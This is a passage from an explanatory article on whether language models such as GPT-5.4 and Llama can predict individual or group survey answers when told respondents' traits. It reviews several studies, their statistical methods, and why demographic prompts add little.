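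The model made little use of this information when it answered. Replacing the entire identity in the prompt moved its predictions by less than 2% of their error. Robbani also fitted a simple classifier to one small component of the model, and the classifier's estimates were 21 to 31% closer to the survey results than the model's own answers. But they revealed almost nothing about which groups were more in favour on a particular question. These results are evidence for two of the explanations. Mistral-7B had learned roughly which groups resemble each other but barely used that knowledge, and it may never have learned the finer differences that a pollster needs.

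### Implicit cues and stated labels

If a model learns about people mostly through their writing, a natural passage may steer it better than a list of traits. Real Facebook comments offered a way to test this. In *Examining the Role of Relationship Alignment in Large Language Models*, Altenburger, Jiang and colleagues (2024) first analysed about 665,000 posts and comments to see how tone varied with the age, gender and friendship of the two people involved. Men's comments, for example, were on average funnier, more insulting and less supportive. They then had Llama 3.0, a 2024 model from Meta, reply to 10,000 of the posts. Some prompts contained only the post, and others also stated the two people's ages and genders and how close they were.

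Given only the post, Llama wrote replies that resembled the human ones to some extent. When the human reply scored 1% higher on a tone such as humour or worry, Llama's scored 0.43% higher on average. Adding all the social information left this figure almost unchanged, at 0.41%.

The information had a worse effect on the differences between groups. Altenburger and colleagues estimated 64 links between social characteristics and tone, such as how much less supportive men's comments were. Stating the characteristics in the prompt significantly changed 21 of these links in Llama's replies, moving 4 closer to the human pattern and 17 further away. Statements about friendship caused most of the shifts away from the human pattern. Stating only the two ages changed little.

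Llama may have succeeded with the bare posts without working out who was replying. If women are more likely than men to answer posts that ask for comfort, a model that writes a comforting reply to every such post will seem to reproduce a gender difference when it has only matched the tone of the post. The researchers adjusted for how likely each person was to comment, but they acknowledge that the adjustment may be too weak.

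This objection doesn't explain why the labels made things worse. Altenburger and colleagues suggest that training data seldom states the characteristics of people in a conversation, so a model has had little practice with such statements. They also think that Llama overreacted to the labels. A post written to a friend often already shows the friendship, so a prompt that adds "you are very close friends" may lead the model to count the same information twice. People replying to a friend also know things that no label contains, such as the games of golf they have played together. Rearranging the information in the prompt and asking the model to reason step by step each reduced the distortion, but replies written without labels still came closest to the human pattern.

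## What happened when GPT-5.4 was told whose choice it was predicting?

Abdel Haq and colleagues tested their doubt in an appendix to their paper by giving GPT-5.4 a few facts about each respondent and checking whether its choices moved closer to that person's. The facts made almost no difference. What we can learn from this about the mapping depends on how well the model did without the facts and how much better any model could have done.

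### Choosing between two lives

A research assistant wrote 28 life stories by early November 2022, before language models were in wide use, and the economists later edited them. Half are about women and half about men. Each story runs three to five paragraphs and covers its protagonist's work, income, family, hobbies, age at death and cause of death. To keep the survey's stories off the web, the economists published an example that was not in the survey. It is about Mia Cassopolis, who grows up playing country music with her father and brothers, tours the South in a family band, collects cowboy boots, never marries and dies of meningitis.

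Respondents read two stories about people of the same sex and answered the question "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" The economists randomized each protagonist's age at death between 60 and 90, year of death between 2000 and 2019, and household income between two-thirds and four-thirds of a typical figure for the occupation. In a random quarter of the pairs, one story contained a sentence about hardship at work, and in a separately chosen random quarter, one contained a sentence about good health. If people choose a story more often when its protagonist dies at 88 than when she dies at 62, the extra years are the reason, because nothing else in the story changes systematically with them. These variations produced 21,270 different pairs.

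The respondents were American users of Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In March and April 2025, each of them judged six pairs. Those who came back about four weeks later judged six more, including one they had already seen. The economists excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on any pair or failed a check for AI-generated answers, which left 2,907 people and 29,748 choices. They then weighted the remaining people to match American adults on age, gender, race, education and income.

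GPT-5.4 received the same pairs, one at a time, and was told it was an adult American. In the "direct" version, it could answer only with the letter A or B. In the "reasoned" version, it worked through the question first.

The human results were unpublished at that point, so the model can't have memorised them. Chandra et al. (2025) had publicly registered the survey for *Living Large or Long* in March 2025, but the registration describes only the design. GPT-5.4 may still have drawn on older research into how people trade money against length of life, though that research would help it less with the value of a life like Mia's.

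### How well GPT-5.4 knew the majority

When two people judged the same pair of stories, they chose the same story 61% of the time and different stories 39% of the time. People chose each story in a pair about equally often on average, so the correlation between their choices is the difference between these percentages, 0.217 before rounding. GPT-5.4's choices predicted a respondent's choice better than another person's did, with correlations of 0.326 for direct choices and 0.356 for reasoned choices, which correspond to agreement of about 66% and 68%.

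Abdel Haq and colleagues warn against concluding that the model knows people better than they know themselves. GPT-5.4 answers more consistently than a person does, and it may choose as the typical American would, while an individual respondent's tastes differ. They use a decomposition model, a small set of equations, to separate random answers, real disagreement between people, and the model's knowledge of what most people prefer.

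The equations start with people who judged the same pair twice. Their two answers correlated at 0.489, which means that they chose the same story about 74% of the time. The economists assume that everyone has a stable preference in each pair but answers at random in some share of cases, the noise rate. Two answers by the same person are related only if neither is random, so

test-retest correlation = (1 − noise rate)²

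The square root of 0.489 is 0.699, which gives a noise rate of 0.301, meaning that people answered as if they had tossed a coin in 30% of cases. By the same formula, GPT-5.4's noise rate was 8.8% for direct choices and 6.4% for reasoned ones.

Noise alone can't explain why two people agree less often than one person agrees with himself. The rest is real disagreement. If a share q of people truly prefers the first of two stories, then

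correlation between two people = (1 − noise rate)² × average of (2q − 1)²

The last factor ranges from 0, if every pair splits people evenly, to 1, if everyone agrees on every pair. Here it is 0.217 / 0.489, or 0.44. To estimate the typical split from this value, the economists assume that q follows a symmetric beta distribution, whose shape depends on one number. In the distribution that fits their data, nearly unanimous pairs are more common than evenly split ones. It implies that, on average, 20.4% of people truly prefer the story that the majority rejects.

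The last step concerns the model's accuracy. The economists assume that GPT-5.4 identifies the majority's preference in some share of pairs and guesses in the others. Then

correlation with people = accuracy × (1 − human noise) × (1 − GPT noise) × (1 − 2 × minority share)

For direct choices, the three factors after accuracy are 0.699, 0.912 and 0.592. Their product, 0.38, is the value a model with perfect knowledge of majorities would reach. GPT-5.4 reached 0.326, or 86% of that limit, so its estimated accuracy is 86%. For reasoned choices, the limit is 0.39 and the estimated accuracy is 92%. Half of the model's guesses on the remaining pairs would also match the majority, so under these assumptions its stable choice matches the majority in about 93% of pairs for direct choices and 96% for reasoned choices.

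Both accuracy figures have standard errors of about 12 percentage points, so the economists can't rule out an accuracy of 100%. Much of the uncertainty comes from estimating how much people agree with each other. Few respondents saw the same pair, because there were more than 21,000, and the correlation of 0.217 has a standard error of 0.043. Still, the estimates suggest that GPT-5.4 had little room to improve at predicting the average American's choices, and that any large improvement would have to come from predicting how individuals differ from the average.

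### What a longer life is worth

Two judges can agree on which life is better but disagree about how much better. The economists therefore also estimated how strongly each detail of a story affects choices, and divided each estimate by the effect of income. This shows how much income each detail, such as a longer life, is worth. Dividing also removes most of the effect of noise. If 30% of answers are random, every effect shrinks by 30%, so their ratios stay the same.

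GPT-5.4's direct choices responded 1.27 times as strongly to income as people's did, and 1.84 times as strongly to length of life. The price of longevity in income is the ratio of these two responses, so the model's price was about 44% above the human one, with a 95% interval from roughly 2% below to 91% above. For avoiding hardship at work, the model's price was 32% below the human one, with an interval from 66% below to 3% above. Abdel Haq and colleagues emphasise that they can't reject equality in either case, but the interval for longevity also includes a price almost twice the human one.

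Reasoning made the prices less accurate, although it had improved the predictions of choices. With reasoning, the model's price for longevity was 126% above the human price, a difference whose margin of error excludes zero. Its price for avoiding hardship was 75% too high, but that margin includes zero. The economists suggest that reasoning draws attention to the most striking features of a story, while weighing income against years of life may depend more on intuition.

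The 28 stories also differ in details the economists did not randomise, such as marriages, careers and friendships. The economists estimated how much income these fixed details were worth in each story, to people and to GPT-5.4, and compared the two sets of values. A slope of 1 means that a story worth 20% more income than average to people is also worth 20% more to the model. For direct choices, the slope was 1.00, with an uncertainty range of about 0.6 to 1.4, and human values accounted for 84% of the variation in the model's values. For reasoned choices, the slope was 1.28 and human values accounted for 58% of the variation.

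The match varies across OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 and o3, a reasoning model, produced broadly similar results, but the small GPT-4o mini undervalued longevity by 72%. In its direct choices, GPT-5.4 leaned towards the story it saw second, and this bias was about five times as strong as people's slight bias towards the first.

### Adding facts about the respondent

For the conditioning test, Abdel Haq and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on the same pairs again. One version of the prompt included the respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children. Another added the respondent's answers, on a scale from 0 to 10, to eight questions about how willing they were to take risks, give to good causes and wait for a later benefit, and how well several statements described them. One statement was "Living a long life is very important to me." Others dealt with financial comfort, extra work for higher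 pay, and death as an alternative to debilitating pain. Another addressed the experiment's central trade-off, between a longer life with fewer luxuries and a shorter one with greater comforts.

The table gives the main results. Its longevity and hardship rows show how far the model's price was above or below the human price.

| | Direct, no facts | Direct, four traits | Direct, traits and attitudes | Reasoned, no facts | Reasoned, four traits | Reasoned, traits and attitudes |
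|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people's choices | 0.326 | 0.330 | 0.356 | 0.356 | 0.360 | 0.331 |
| Test-retest correlation | 0.832 | 0.794 | 0.801 | 0.876 | 0.755 | 0.705 |
| Noise rate | 8.8% | 10.9% | 10.5% | 6.4% | 13.1% | 16.0% |
| Correlation with choices made without facts | – | 0.721 | 0.648 | – | 0.614 | 0.591 |
| Story values: slope | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.84 | 1.28 | 1.44 | 0.41 |
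| Story values: share of variation explained | 84% | 73% | 82% | 59% | 68% | 32% |
| Price of longevity | +44% | +61% | +35% | +126% | +95% | +64% |
| Price of avoiding hardship | −32% | −16% | −25% | +75% | +44% | −53% |

The four traits raised the correlation with people by 0.004 in both versions, less than the standard error of 0.007 on each figure. The attitudes raised the direct version's correlation from 0.330 to 0.356 but lowered the reasoned version's from 0.360 to 0.331. The best of the four personalised results, 0.360, was barely above the reasoned version's 0.356 without any facts.

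Adding the four traits to the prompt changed some of GPT-5.4's choices. About 14% of its direct choices differed from those it had made without the traits, compared with 8% when it answered the same prompt again. For reasoned choices, the figures were 19% and 6%. Agreement with the respondents hardly changed, so the differing choices must have created about as many matches as they removed, or roughly seven of each per 100 direct choices.

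Seven successful switches out of 14 are compatible with GPT-5.4 having learned a little about how the traits matter, or nothing. Random switches would have succeeded only about five times, because the original choice already matched the respondent's 66% of the time. But a model switches most easily when it rates two stories almost equally, and people are probably divided over many of those pairs too. In such pairs, a switch that has nothing to do with the respondent also succeeds about half the time.

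The prices and story values moved without a clear pattern. All four slopes ended up further from 1, though only the last, 0.41, is clearly different from 1. Seven of the eight personalised prices came closer to the human ones, but most moved by less than their standard errors. Abdel Haq and colleagues call the results for prices mixed. Even if these measures were precise, they would be a poor test of the mapping because they combine all respondents' choices. A model can match the population's price for longevity without correctly predicting whether older people value it more than younger people do.

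### How much better could the model have done?

Perfect knowledge of majorities would have given a correlation of about 0.38 for direct choices. If GPT-5.4 knew each respondent's stable preference in every pair, only the noise on both sides would reduce the correlation. By the same equations, it would be 0.699 × 0.912, or about 0.64 (a figure the paper doesn't report), which corresponds to 82% agreement. The four traits raised the correlation by just over 1% of the difference between 0.326 and 0.64, and the traits and attitudes together raised it by about 10% of that difference.

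No model could reach 0.64 with four traits, because two married women of 50 with two children can still want different lives. If the traits predict nothing about people's choices, the limit stays at 0.38. The true limit lies between these figures and depends on how much people with identical traits disagree. The economists could not estimate this disagreement for people with the same traits and attitudes, because almost no two respondents gave the same answers to everything. They therefore report no accuracy figure for the personalised prompts.

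The extra noise may also hide a small gain. Dividing each correlation by the square root of the model's own test-retest correlation estimates the correlation GPT-5.4 would have reached if it had always answered the same prompt the same way. This calculation, which the paper doesn't make, gives 0.36 for direct choices without facts, 0.37 with the traits and 0.40 with the attitudes as well. For reasoned choices, the figures are 0.38, 0.41 and 0.39. All four personalised versions therefore improve slightly on their starting points, but a noise-free model given only the majorities would also reach 0.41. The gains could come from using the questionnaire answers to better predict what Americans in general choose, without connecting those answers to any particular person's choice.

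The correction assumes that noise is equally common in every pair, which is doubtful. In a preliminary test with the older GPT-4o, the economists reversed the order of the two stories. This shifted the model's probabilities by about 11 percentage points when the model was at least 80% certain, and by about 28 when it was less than 60% certain. If noise is concentrated in close pairs, removing it helps less than the formula implies. Asking GPT-5.4 many times about each respondent and keeping its most frequent answer would test this directly. Repeating the test with another respondent's profile would show whether any gain depends on using the right person's profile.

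### Why a single letter is a weak test of the mapping

Even traits that matter a lot to people may hardly raise the correlation, because GPT-5.4 has to answer A or B. As in the guessing game with young and old people, a difference between groups improves the guesses only when their majorities favour different stories.

Even then, the improvement is small. Suppose 95% of parents and 45% of childless people truly prefer story A, and the groups are equally large. A model given no facts about the people predicts A for everyone and matches 70% of true preferences. A model that has learned how the groups differ, and is told who is a parent, predicts B for the childless and matches 75%. At the noise rates Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate, observed agreement would rise only from about 63% to 66%, despite the 50-percentage-point gap between the groups. The average gain over all pairs would be smaller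 still, because many pairs are nearly unanimous.

A test of the mapping would compare groups. For example, it could check whether GPT-5.4 chooses longer lives more often when it answers for older respondents, and whether the difference is as large as among real people. The choices from the conditioning test would be enough for a first attempt, but the paper reports no results by age, gender or family situation. *Necessary for What?* (2026), an audit of simulated survey respondents, gives a reason to expect a different answer from such a comparison, because it found that a respondent's own profile improved predictions of individual answers only slightly but improved comparisons between groups more.

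### Why GPT-5.4 may have gained so little

The weak result for the four traits fits the economists' suspicion that a model can't learn how preferences vary with personal traits from text that rarely describes its authors. The result for the attitudes fits less well, because a model hardly needs to know who wrote a text to learn how attitudes relate to choices. Someone who writes that she would give anything for ten more years with her grandchildren expresses a value and a choice in the same sentence, and a reader can learn how the two are connected without knowing her age or sex. If missing information about authors were the only obstacle, the eight answers about attitudes should have helped much more than the four traits did, provided that those answers predict people's choices at all.

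These answers may predict less than the wording of the questions suggests. Respondents rated financial comfort an average of 8.1 out of 10 and a long life 7.5, but someone who rates both highly hasn't said which she would give up. The stories also include things the questions don't cover, such as music, faith and friendship. Carelessness is a less likely explanation, because when respondents answered the same questions again in the second survey, the correlations between their first and second answers ranged from 0.62 to 0.84, higher than for their choices between stories.

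GPT-5.4 may also have understood the answers but given them the wrong weight. After it read the attitudes, the reasoned version's price of longevity, price of avoiding hardship and story values all fell relative to people's. Each of these is a ratio with income in the denominator, so they would all fall if the model gave more weight to income. Three of the eight questions mention pay, finances or material comforts, and the model might well dwell on them when it reasons about a respondent's profile. This explanation is a guess from the pattern of results. Altenburger and colleagues suspected something similar of Llama, which seemed to overreact when a prompt stated that two people were friends.

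If so, the problem lies in how the model uses information, and different instructions or post-training might reduce it. The experiment can't show whether they would. All the models were instruction-tuned OpenAI models, and only GPT-5.4 received facts about respondents. Without a base model for comparison, it's impossible to tell whether post-training weakened a link learned in pretraining. Abdel Haq and colleagues leave open how post-training contributes and how to prompt a model for the preferences of particular groups.

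The choice of traits is another reason for caution. The economists recorded income, education and race and used them to weight the sample, but did not give these traits to GPT-5.4. Income is the most serious omission because the two lives in every pair differ in income, and a person who lives on $35,000 a year may see the step from $83,000 to $124,000 differently from someone who earns $200,000. The prompts also left out religion and politics. One of the published examples describes the life of Ryan, a head pastor, which a churchgoer and an atheist could easily disagree about.

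Most importantly, the paper does not estimate how well age, gender, marital status and number of children predict the human choices. A statistical model fitted to those choices could provide that estimate. The survey was large enough to make this worth trying, and when Chandra et al. registered it, they listed studying differences by respondent characteristics among its benefits. Without such an estimate, we can't tell whether the gain of 0.004 is most of the improvement possible from the four traits or a small fraction of it.

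## How much do personal characteristics predict about preferences at all?

Adding a respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children to the prompt hardly improved GPT-5.4's predictions. One possible reason is that these traits have little to do with which life a person prefers. Abdel Haq and colleagues have not published a figure for this, but researchers have measured how well personal characteristics predict many other preferences and opinions.

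### How much a 20-point gap explains

Statisticians usually express predictive power as a share of variance. Variance measures how far individual answers lie from the average. For a yes-or-no question, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0, it is the mean of each person's squared distance from the average. In the invented population where 70% of the young and 50% of the old say yes, the average is 0.6 and the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

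Now replace each person's answer with the average of their age group. Every young person has 0.7 and every old person 0.5, so all of them are 0.1 away from the overall average, and the variance of these group averages is 0.1² = 0.01. The share that age explains is

0.01 / 0.24 ≈ 4%

The other 96% is disagreement among people of the same age group.

If the two groups are equally large and the population splits evenly on the question, the share of variance explained is the square of the gap between them. A gap of 10 percentage points explains 1% of the variance, 20 points explains 4%, and 50 points explains 25%. Differences that would be major news in an election can therefore look negligible by this measure.

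Whether 4% is useful depends on the purpose. As the earlier guessing game showed, it doesn't help with guessing one person's answer. But a pollster who interviews 1,000 young and 1,000 old people will clearly see the difference, measuring a gap between about 16 and 24 points in 95 out of 100 such surveys. The difference also shows up in individual predictions if we score the predicted probabilities instead of the best guess. Predicting 70% for one group and 50% for the other, instead of 60% for everyone, lowers the average squared error by 4%.

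Careless answers make the link between a trait and a preference look weaker than it is. If people answer at random 30% of the time, as the economists estimated for the life stories, then a 20-point gap in answers reflects a gap of about 29 points in their actual preferences. Age would then explain about 9% of the variance in stable preferences, compared with 4% of the variance in answers.

### Patience, risk and generosity

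The broadest human data on economic preferences come from the Global Preference Survey of about 80,000 people in 76 countries (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018, *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*). It measures patience, willingness to take risks, altruism, trust, and how readily people return favours and punish unfairness. The researchers chose questions that had best predicted what people did in experiments with real stakes. To measure patience, they had respondents choose five times between a payment today and a larger one in 12 months, raising or lowering the later amount depending on the previous choice. Respondents also rated their own willingness to wait.

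Nationality explains between 7.0% (for punishing unfairness) and 13.5% (for patience) of the variance in preferences. Preferences therefore vary far more within countries than between them.

Women were less willing to take risks than men by 0.17 standard deviations, a gap that explains only about 0.7% of the variance. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen man is more willing to take risks than a randomly chosen woman in about 55% of pairs. The difference is still real and widespread, since women were less willing to take risks in 95% of the countries. Age matters more. The regression coefficients imply that people of 65 score almost half a standard deviation below people of 25, so the younger person is more willing to take risks in about 63% of such pairs. For patience, the gap between men and women was only 0.06 standard deviations, and in almost a third of countries women were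 no less patient than men.

Country, gender, age and self-rated maths skill together explain between 11% and 17% of the variance, depending on the preference. Some of the remaining variance is measurement noise, since Falk and colleagues put typical test-retest correlations for single questions of this kind at 0.5 to 0.6. Correcting for this noise by dividing by 0.5 raises the share of variance in patience explained by country from 13.5% to 27%, which still leaves most of the variation within countries.

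The links between traits and preferences also vary between countries. In the mostly rich countries of the OECD, patience rises with age and then falls, while elsewhere it only falls. A model that had learned the OECD pattern perfectly from American text would mislead a researcher who asked it to answer as a young Nigerian and then as an old one.

### Votes, attitudes and judgments about texts

Political choices can be much more predictable. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, found that a regression explained 72% of the variance in how Americans voted for president in 2012. The regression used political attitudes and behaviour as well as demographics, so traits such as age and income would explain less on their own. Hu and Collier suggest that polarisation has made votes easier to predict.

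They ran the same kind of analysis on ten datasets in which annotators, people who rate texts for researchers, had judged how toxic, polite, ironic or socially acceptable something was. After separating the effect of the text from that of the reader, they found that personal variables explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance. The highest figure again came from a dataset that recorded attitudes and behaviour. Their regressions only added up the separate effects of the traits, so they would miss patterns such as an age difference that exists only among women.

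The same personal characteristic can predict some attitudes much better than others. Using the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) calculated in *When Synthetic Users Fail* that political views explain about 10% of the variance in attitudes to gender roles, but only about 1.5% of the variance in confidence in banks.

The last column of the table shows each share as a gap between two equal-sized groups on a yes-or-no question that splits the population evenly.

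| What people differ on | Predictor | Variance explained | Equivalent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote for US president, 2012 | Demographics, attitudes and behaviour | 72% | 85 points |
| Patience, 76 countries | Country | 13.5% | 37 points |
| Toxicity of online comments | Demographics, attitudes and behaviour | 10.6% | 33 points |
| Gender roles, US | Political views | about 10% | 32 points |
| Punishing unfairness, 76 countries | Country | 7.0% | 26 points |
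| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | Demographics | 2.9% | 17 points |
| Confidence in banks, US | Political views | about 1.5% | 12 points |
| Politeness of emails | Demographics | 1.4% | 12 points |
| Willingness to take risks, 76 countries | Gender | about 0.7% | 8 points |

Personal information predicts a choice well when that choice has come to signal group membership, as voting has in the United States. For most everyday judgments, age, sex and education predict little. A choice between two lives involves money, family, faith and health, and political parties don't campaign on it, so it probably belongs in the lower half of the table. This placement is a guess, and religion or income might predict the choice better than the four traits GPT-5.4 received.

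### Measuring how much a model could gain

A fair test of a language model has to establish how much anyone could gain from the traits. Researchers can fit a statistical model, such as a regression, to some respondents' answers twice, once with the traits and once without. They then use both versions to predict the answers of other respondents. The improvement from the first version to the second is the gain available, and the language model's own improvement on the same people can be set against it:

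share of available gain = (language model with traits − without) / (statistical model with traits − without)

Suppose adding the traits improves the regression's predictions by 3 points and the language model's by half a point. The language model then gained a sixth as much as the regression did. If neither improves, the result is no evidence that the language model hasn't learned how preferences vary with the traits.

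The score has to reflect changes in probability, because accuracy can miss a 20-point gap altogether. The model also has to be tested on people who weren't in its training data. A flexible enough model can learn that the one Pacific Islander in his late forties in that data rated everything as polite. If it is then tested on his ratings, it will seem to have learned something about Pacific Islanders in general.

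### Training a model on people whose traits are known

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) combined five datasets in which American annotators had judged how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text was. In total, 2,614 people gave 147,297 ratings of 21,632 texts, and the data include each person's age, gender, race and education.

Using these ratings, they trained Llama 3 8B, a small base model from Meta, to predict how a given person would rate a given text. Each version received the text, either alone or with the annotator's four traits, an arbitrary number identifying the annotator, or both. They trained each version 30 times with different random starting conditions and scored it by macro-averaged F1, a measure of correct guesses that gives each possible rating equal weight, however rare.

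The traits improved predictions on all five tasks when the model was tested on new texts rated by people who were also in the training data. Each person's identifying number improved predictions much more, and adding the traits to the number made no substantial difference. The traits barely helped when the model was tested on people who weren't in the training data.

To find out what the model had learned from the traits, Orlikowski and colleagues separated annotators with a unique profile from those with a common one. In the intimacy data, for example, 16 annotators were white women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree, but only one was an Asian woman aged 35 to 39 with a graduate degree. Predictions improved most for annotators with unique profiles and did not improve consistently for those with common ones. The model had mostly used rare combinations of traits to identify individual annotators.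 The researchers mention that people with rare profiles may instead have had experiences that shape their judgments more strongly, but this would not explain why the gain vanished for new people.

The lack of author labels in training text, a suspected reason that models fail, cannot explain the failure in this experiment. Every rating had a label, and the model still learned almost nothing that carried over to people outside its training data.

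Personal characteristics may well help models little because they only weakly predict the ratings. Hu and Collier analysed the same sources and found that personal variables explained 2.9% of the variance in offensiveness ratings, 1.4% in politeness and 3.6% in sentiment. Even a perfect model would gain little from these variables. Macro-averaged F1 could also miss real differences in how often groups choose each rating, because it scores only the model's single best guess.

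There may also have been too few people. The model trained on thousands of ratings per task, but these came from only 86 people for safety, between 182 and 354 for intimacy, offensiveness and politeness, and 1,036 for sentiment. Four traits produce hundreds of combinations, so most appeared once or not at all. The test groups were smaller, with 25 people for safety and 53 each for intimacy and offensiveness. Repeating the training 30 times measures how much the results vary between runs, but not how they would change with a different test group.

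The small gain therefore doesn't show that men and women, or young and old people, judge texts alike. It is also weak evidence about pretraining, because the researchers aimed to teach the model the link between traits and judgments from scratch with labelled examples. For comparison, they gave the traits to an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B without this training. Its score rose by about 3 points on politeness and mostly stayed the same or fell slightly on the other tasks.

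### Language models against statistical models

It is easier to test whether language models have learned how preferences vary with personal characteristics on surveys where those characteristics strongly predict the answers. In the second part of their study, Hu and Collier used 600 respondents and 21 questions from the 2012 American National Election Studies, the survey behind the voting figure. They varied how much personal information each prompt contained, which produced 42 tests. The share of variance that a regression could explain ranged from almost none in some tests to most of it in others.

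The language models explained more of the variance where the regression also explained more. Tulu 2, an instruction-tuned version of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, captured 81% of the variance that the regression explained, without access to the respondents' answers to the target questions. Where the regression explained less than 10% of the variance, the language models often explained none.

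These models date from 2023, but the result is still the clearest sign that pretraining can teach strong links between personal information and political choices. It is less informative about demographics alone, because many of the prompts included attitudes. It also doesn't show whether the models got the size of the differences right. The measure tracks whether predictions rise and fall with people's answers, so a model that doubled every difference would score the same.

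Chen and colleagues compared newer language models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two versions of Llama 3) with stronger statistical models. They used 10 questions from the General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, for which their sample covered 63 countries. They fitted the statistical models to half of the respondents and tested all the models on the other half. The main baseline was a lookup table that returns the most common answer among people with the same traits.

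On the American questions, the lookup table was right 58.9% of the time, and so was the best language model. A logistic regression, which adds up the influence of each trait to estimate the probability of each answer, reached 62.2%. The profiles included party and political views, which makes prediction easier than it would be from age and sex alone. On the World Values Survey, the table was right about 39% of the time and the language models between 17% and 28%.

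Chen and colleagues conclude that the language models add nothing to what demographics already reveal about an individual. That is right in practice, but the scores combine errors about the average answer with errors about how answers vary with personal traits. The table was built from real answers to each question, so it starts with the correct average. Suppose most people in every country answer 1 on a ten-point scale and a language model usually answers 3. The model will score badly even if it predicts exactly which countries lean higher. Comparing how much each method improves when given the traits would remove the error about the average that all countries share.

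In a Taiwanese election survey, demographics barely improved predictions of individual answers. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) reports that a logistic regression using only demographics predicted 47.0% of answers correctly, against 46.6% for always choosing the most common answer. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, reached 58.3% by using respondents' answers to other questions. The best language model reached 52.1% without any training on the survey. The paper takes the 0.4-point gain as confirmation that demographics carry minimal signal. That is true for predicting individual answers, but Taiwanese age groups could still differ considerably. In the two-group example, age explains 4% of the variance but doesn't improve accuracy at all.

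Statistical models don't set a strict upper limit either. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) treats tuned random forests as an upper bound on how well simulated answers can match individuals. But in the Taiwanese survey, language models averaged 67.2% on questions about the parties' competence, slightly above the random forest's 66.3%. In Chen and colleagues' American data, a random forest reached only 58.3%, almost 4 points below the plain logistic regression. The choice of statistical model can therefore change the estimated limit by more than the traits improve prediction.

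*Necessary for What?* comes closest to the test described above. The audit compared eleven language models with a logistic regression that had the same information about each respondent and was fitted to other people's answers to the same question. Such a regression can't be fitted for questions that no pollster has asked yet, which are the questions where silicon samples would be most useful.

As a control, the audit also gave the language models another respondent's profile in place of the right one, because extra text in a prompt can change a model's answers for reasons unrelated to the person it describes. In one of Hu and Collier's tests, the base model Llama 2 70B explained 17% of the variance in toxicity ratings without the annotator's profile and 40% with it, though a regression could attribute only 3% to the personal variables. Most of that increase can't have come from knowing who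 the annotator was. In the audit, the median model's gains on individuals and on group comparisons disappeared when it received another respondent's profile, but its estimates for the whole population moved about as much with either profile.

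## In opinion surveys, does describing the respondent beat predicting the average?

A model should predict answers to opinion surveys better when it is told who is answering. Party and political views predict many of the answers, and pollsters have published results by group for decades. Researchers have still reached different conclusions since 2023, partly because they gave the models different amounts of information and scored the models differently.

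### Two results from 2023

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023), in *Out of One, Many*, argued that GPT-3's biases follow demographic lines closely enough for researchers to use the model as a stand-in for particular groups. One of their three studies predicted votes, and another used 12 questions from the 2016 American National Election Studies (ANES). As *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) explains, GPT-3 predicted each answer from the same person's answers to all the other questions. Its predictions were fairly well calibrated, meaning that when it gave an answer a 70% chance, people gave that answer about 70% of the time.

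Eleven answers give much more information about a person than age and sex do. The answers, like the attitudes in GPT-5.4's prompts, can help a model that hasn't learned how opinions vary with demographics.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) measured how far language models' answers were from those of 60 American demographic groups in 15 Pew polls. The typical distance was about as large as the distance between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group moved its answers only modestly towards that group's.

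The two results are compatible because predictions can rise and fall with people's answers, as GPT-3's did, and still be far from any group's actual percentages. Neither result shows whether a model does better than the average-only baseline.

### Population Fidelity

da Silva and colleagues made that comparison in September 2026. They used World Values Survey answers from about 27,000 people in Australia, Germany, Mexico, Russia and the United States, collected in three waves between 1995 and 2018. The four questions asked how happy people were, where they stood between left and right, how often they attended religious services, and whether most people can be trusted. Country, wave, sex, age, education, employment and marital status divided the respondents into 687 groups, or 639 for the political question. Each prompt imitated an interview in which the respondent had already given these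 details, and the model supplied the last answer.

The models included GPT-5.6 Terra from OpenAI, the older open model Mixtral, and six newer open models with roughly 2 to 31 billion parameters. Each of the six newer models was also tested in two further versions, one trained on German survey answers and the other on Mexican ones. There were 164 combinations to score, counting each question separately and written answers separately from answer probabilities.

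All the scores use a distance between two sets of answers, measured from 0 to 1. On a yes-or-no question, it is the gap between the two percentages of yes answers. On longer scales, an answer three steps off counts for more than an answer one step off. Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between the model's answers for a group and the group's real answers.

To score differences between groups, da Silva and colleagues took every pair of groups, up to about 236,000 pairs, and measured how far apart the two groups were in the survey and in the model. The structure score is the rank correlation between the two lists of distances. It is 1 if the pairs that differ most in the survey also differ most in the model, and 0 if there is no relation or a negative one. A separate score compares how much groups differ overall in the survey and in the model.

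The median accuracy was 0.83, and the median structure score was 0.06. *Machine Bias* (Boelaert et al., 2025), an earlier study of the same data, stressed that models vary their answers too little from group to group. This was still true of 43 of the 52 combinations that involved Terra or the newer open models as released, but the more basic problem was that the models' answers differed between the wrong groups. The other nine combinations varied their answers too much, and only one of them had a correlation above 0.1 with the survey's pattern.

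The average-only baseline was hard to beat.

| Question | Accuracy of the baseline | Median model, written answers | Median model, answer probabilities | Combinations that beat the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 5 of 41 |
| Left or right | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0 of 41 |
| Religious attendance | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 1 of 41 |
| Trust in people | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 1 of 41 |

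The seven combinations that beat the baseline did so by at most 0.036. The median combination's error was 56% larger than the baseline's, and 52 combinations had more than twice the baseline's error. The researchers then repeated the comparison within 30 categories, such as women, Russians or retired people, using each category's average as the baseline. Excluding Mixtral, the models beat the baseline in 157 of 4,440 comparisons.

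### How a model can know about groups and still lose

The structure score was above zero in 134 of the 164 combinations, so most of the models had captured something about how the groups differ. Many had captured very little, and this count treats a correlation of 0.01 the same as one of 0.5. But if the models had captured nothing about the groups, about half of the correlations should have been negative, and only 30 were zero or below, with none lower than −0.026.

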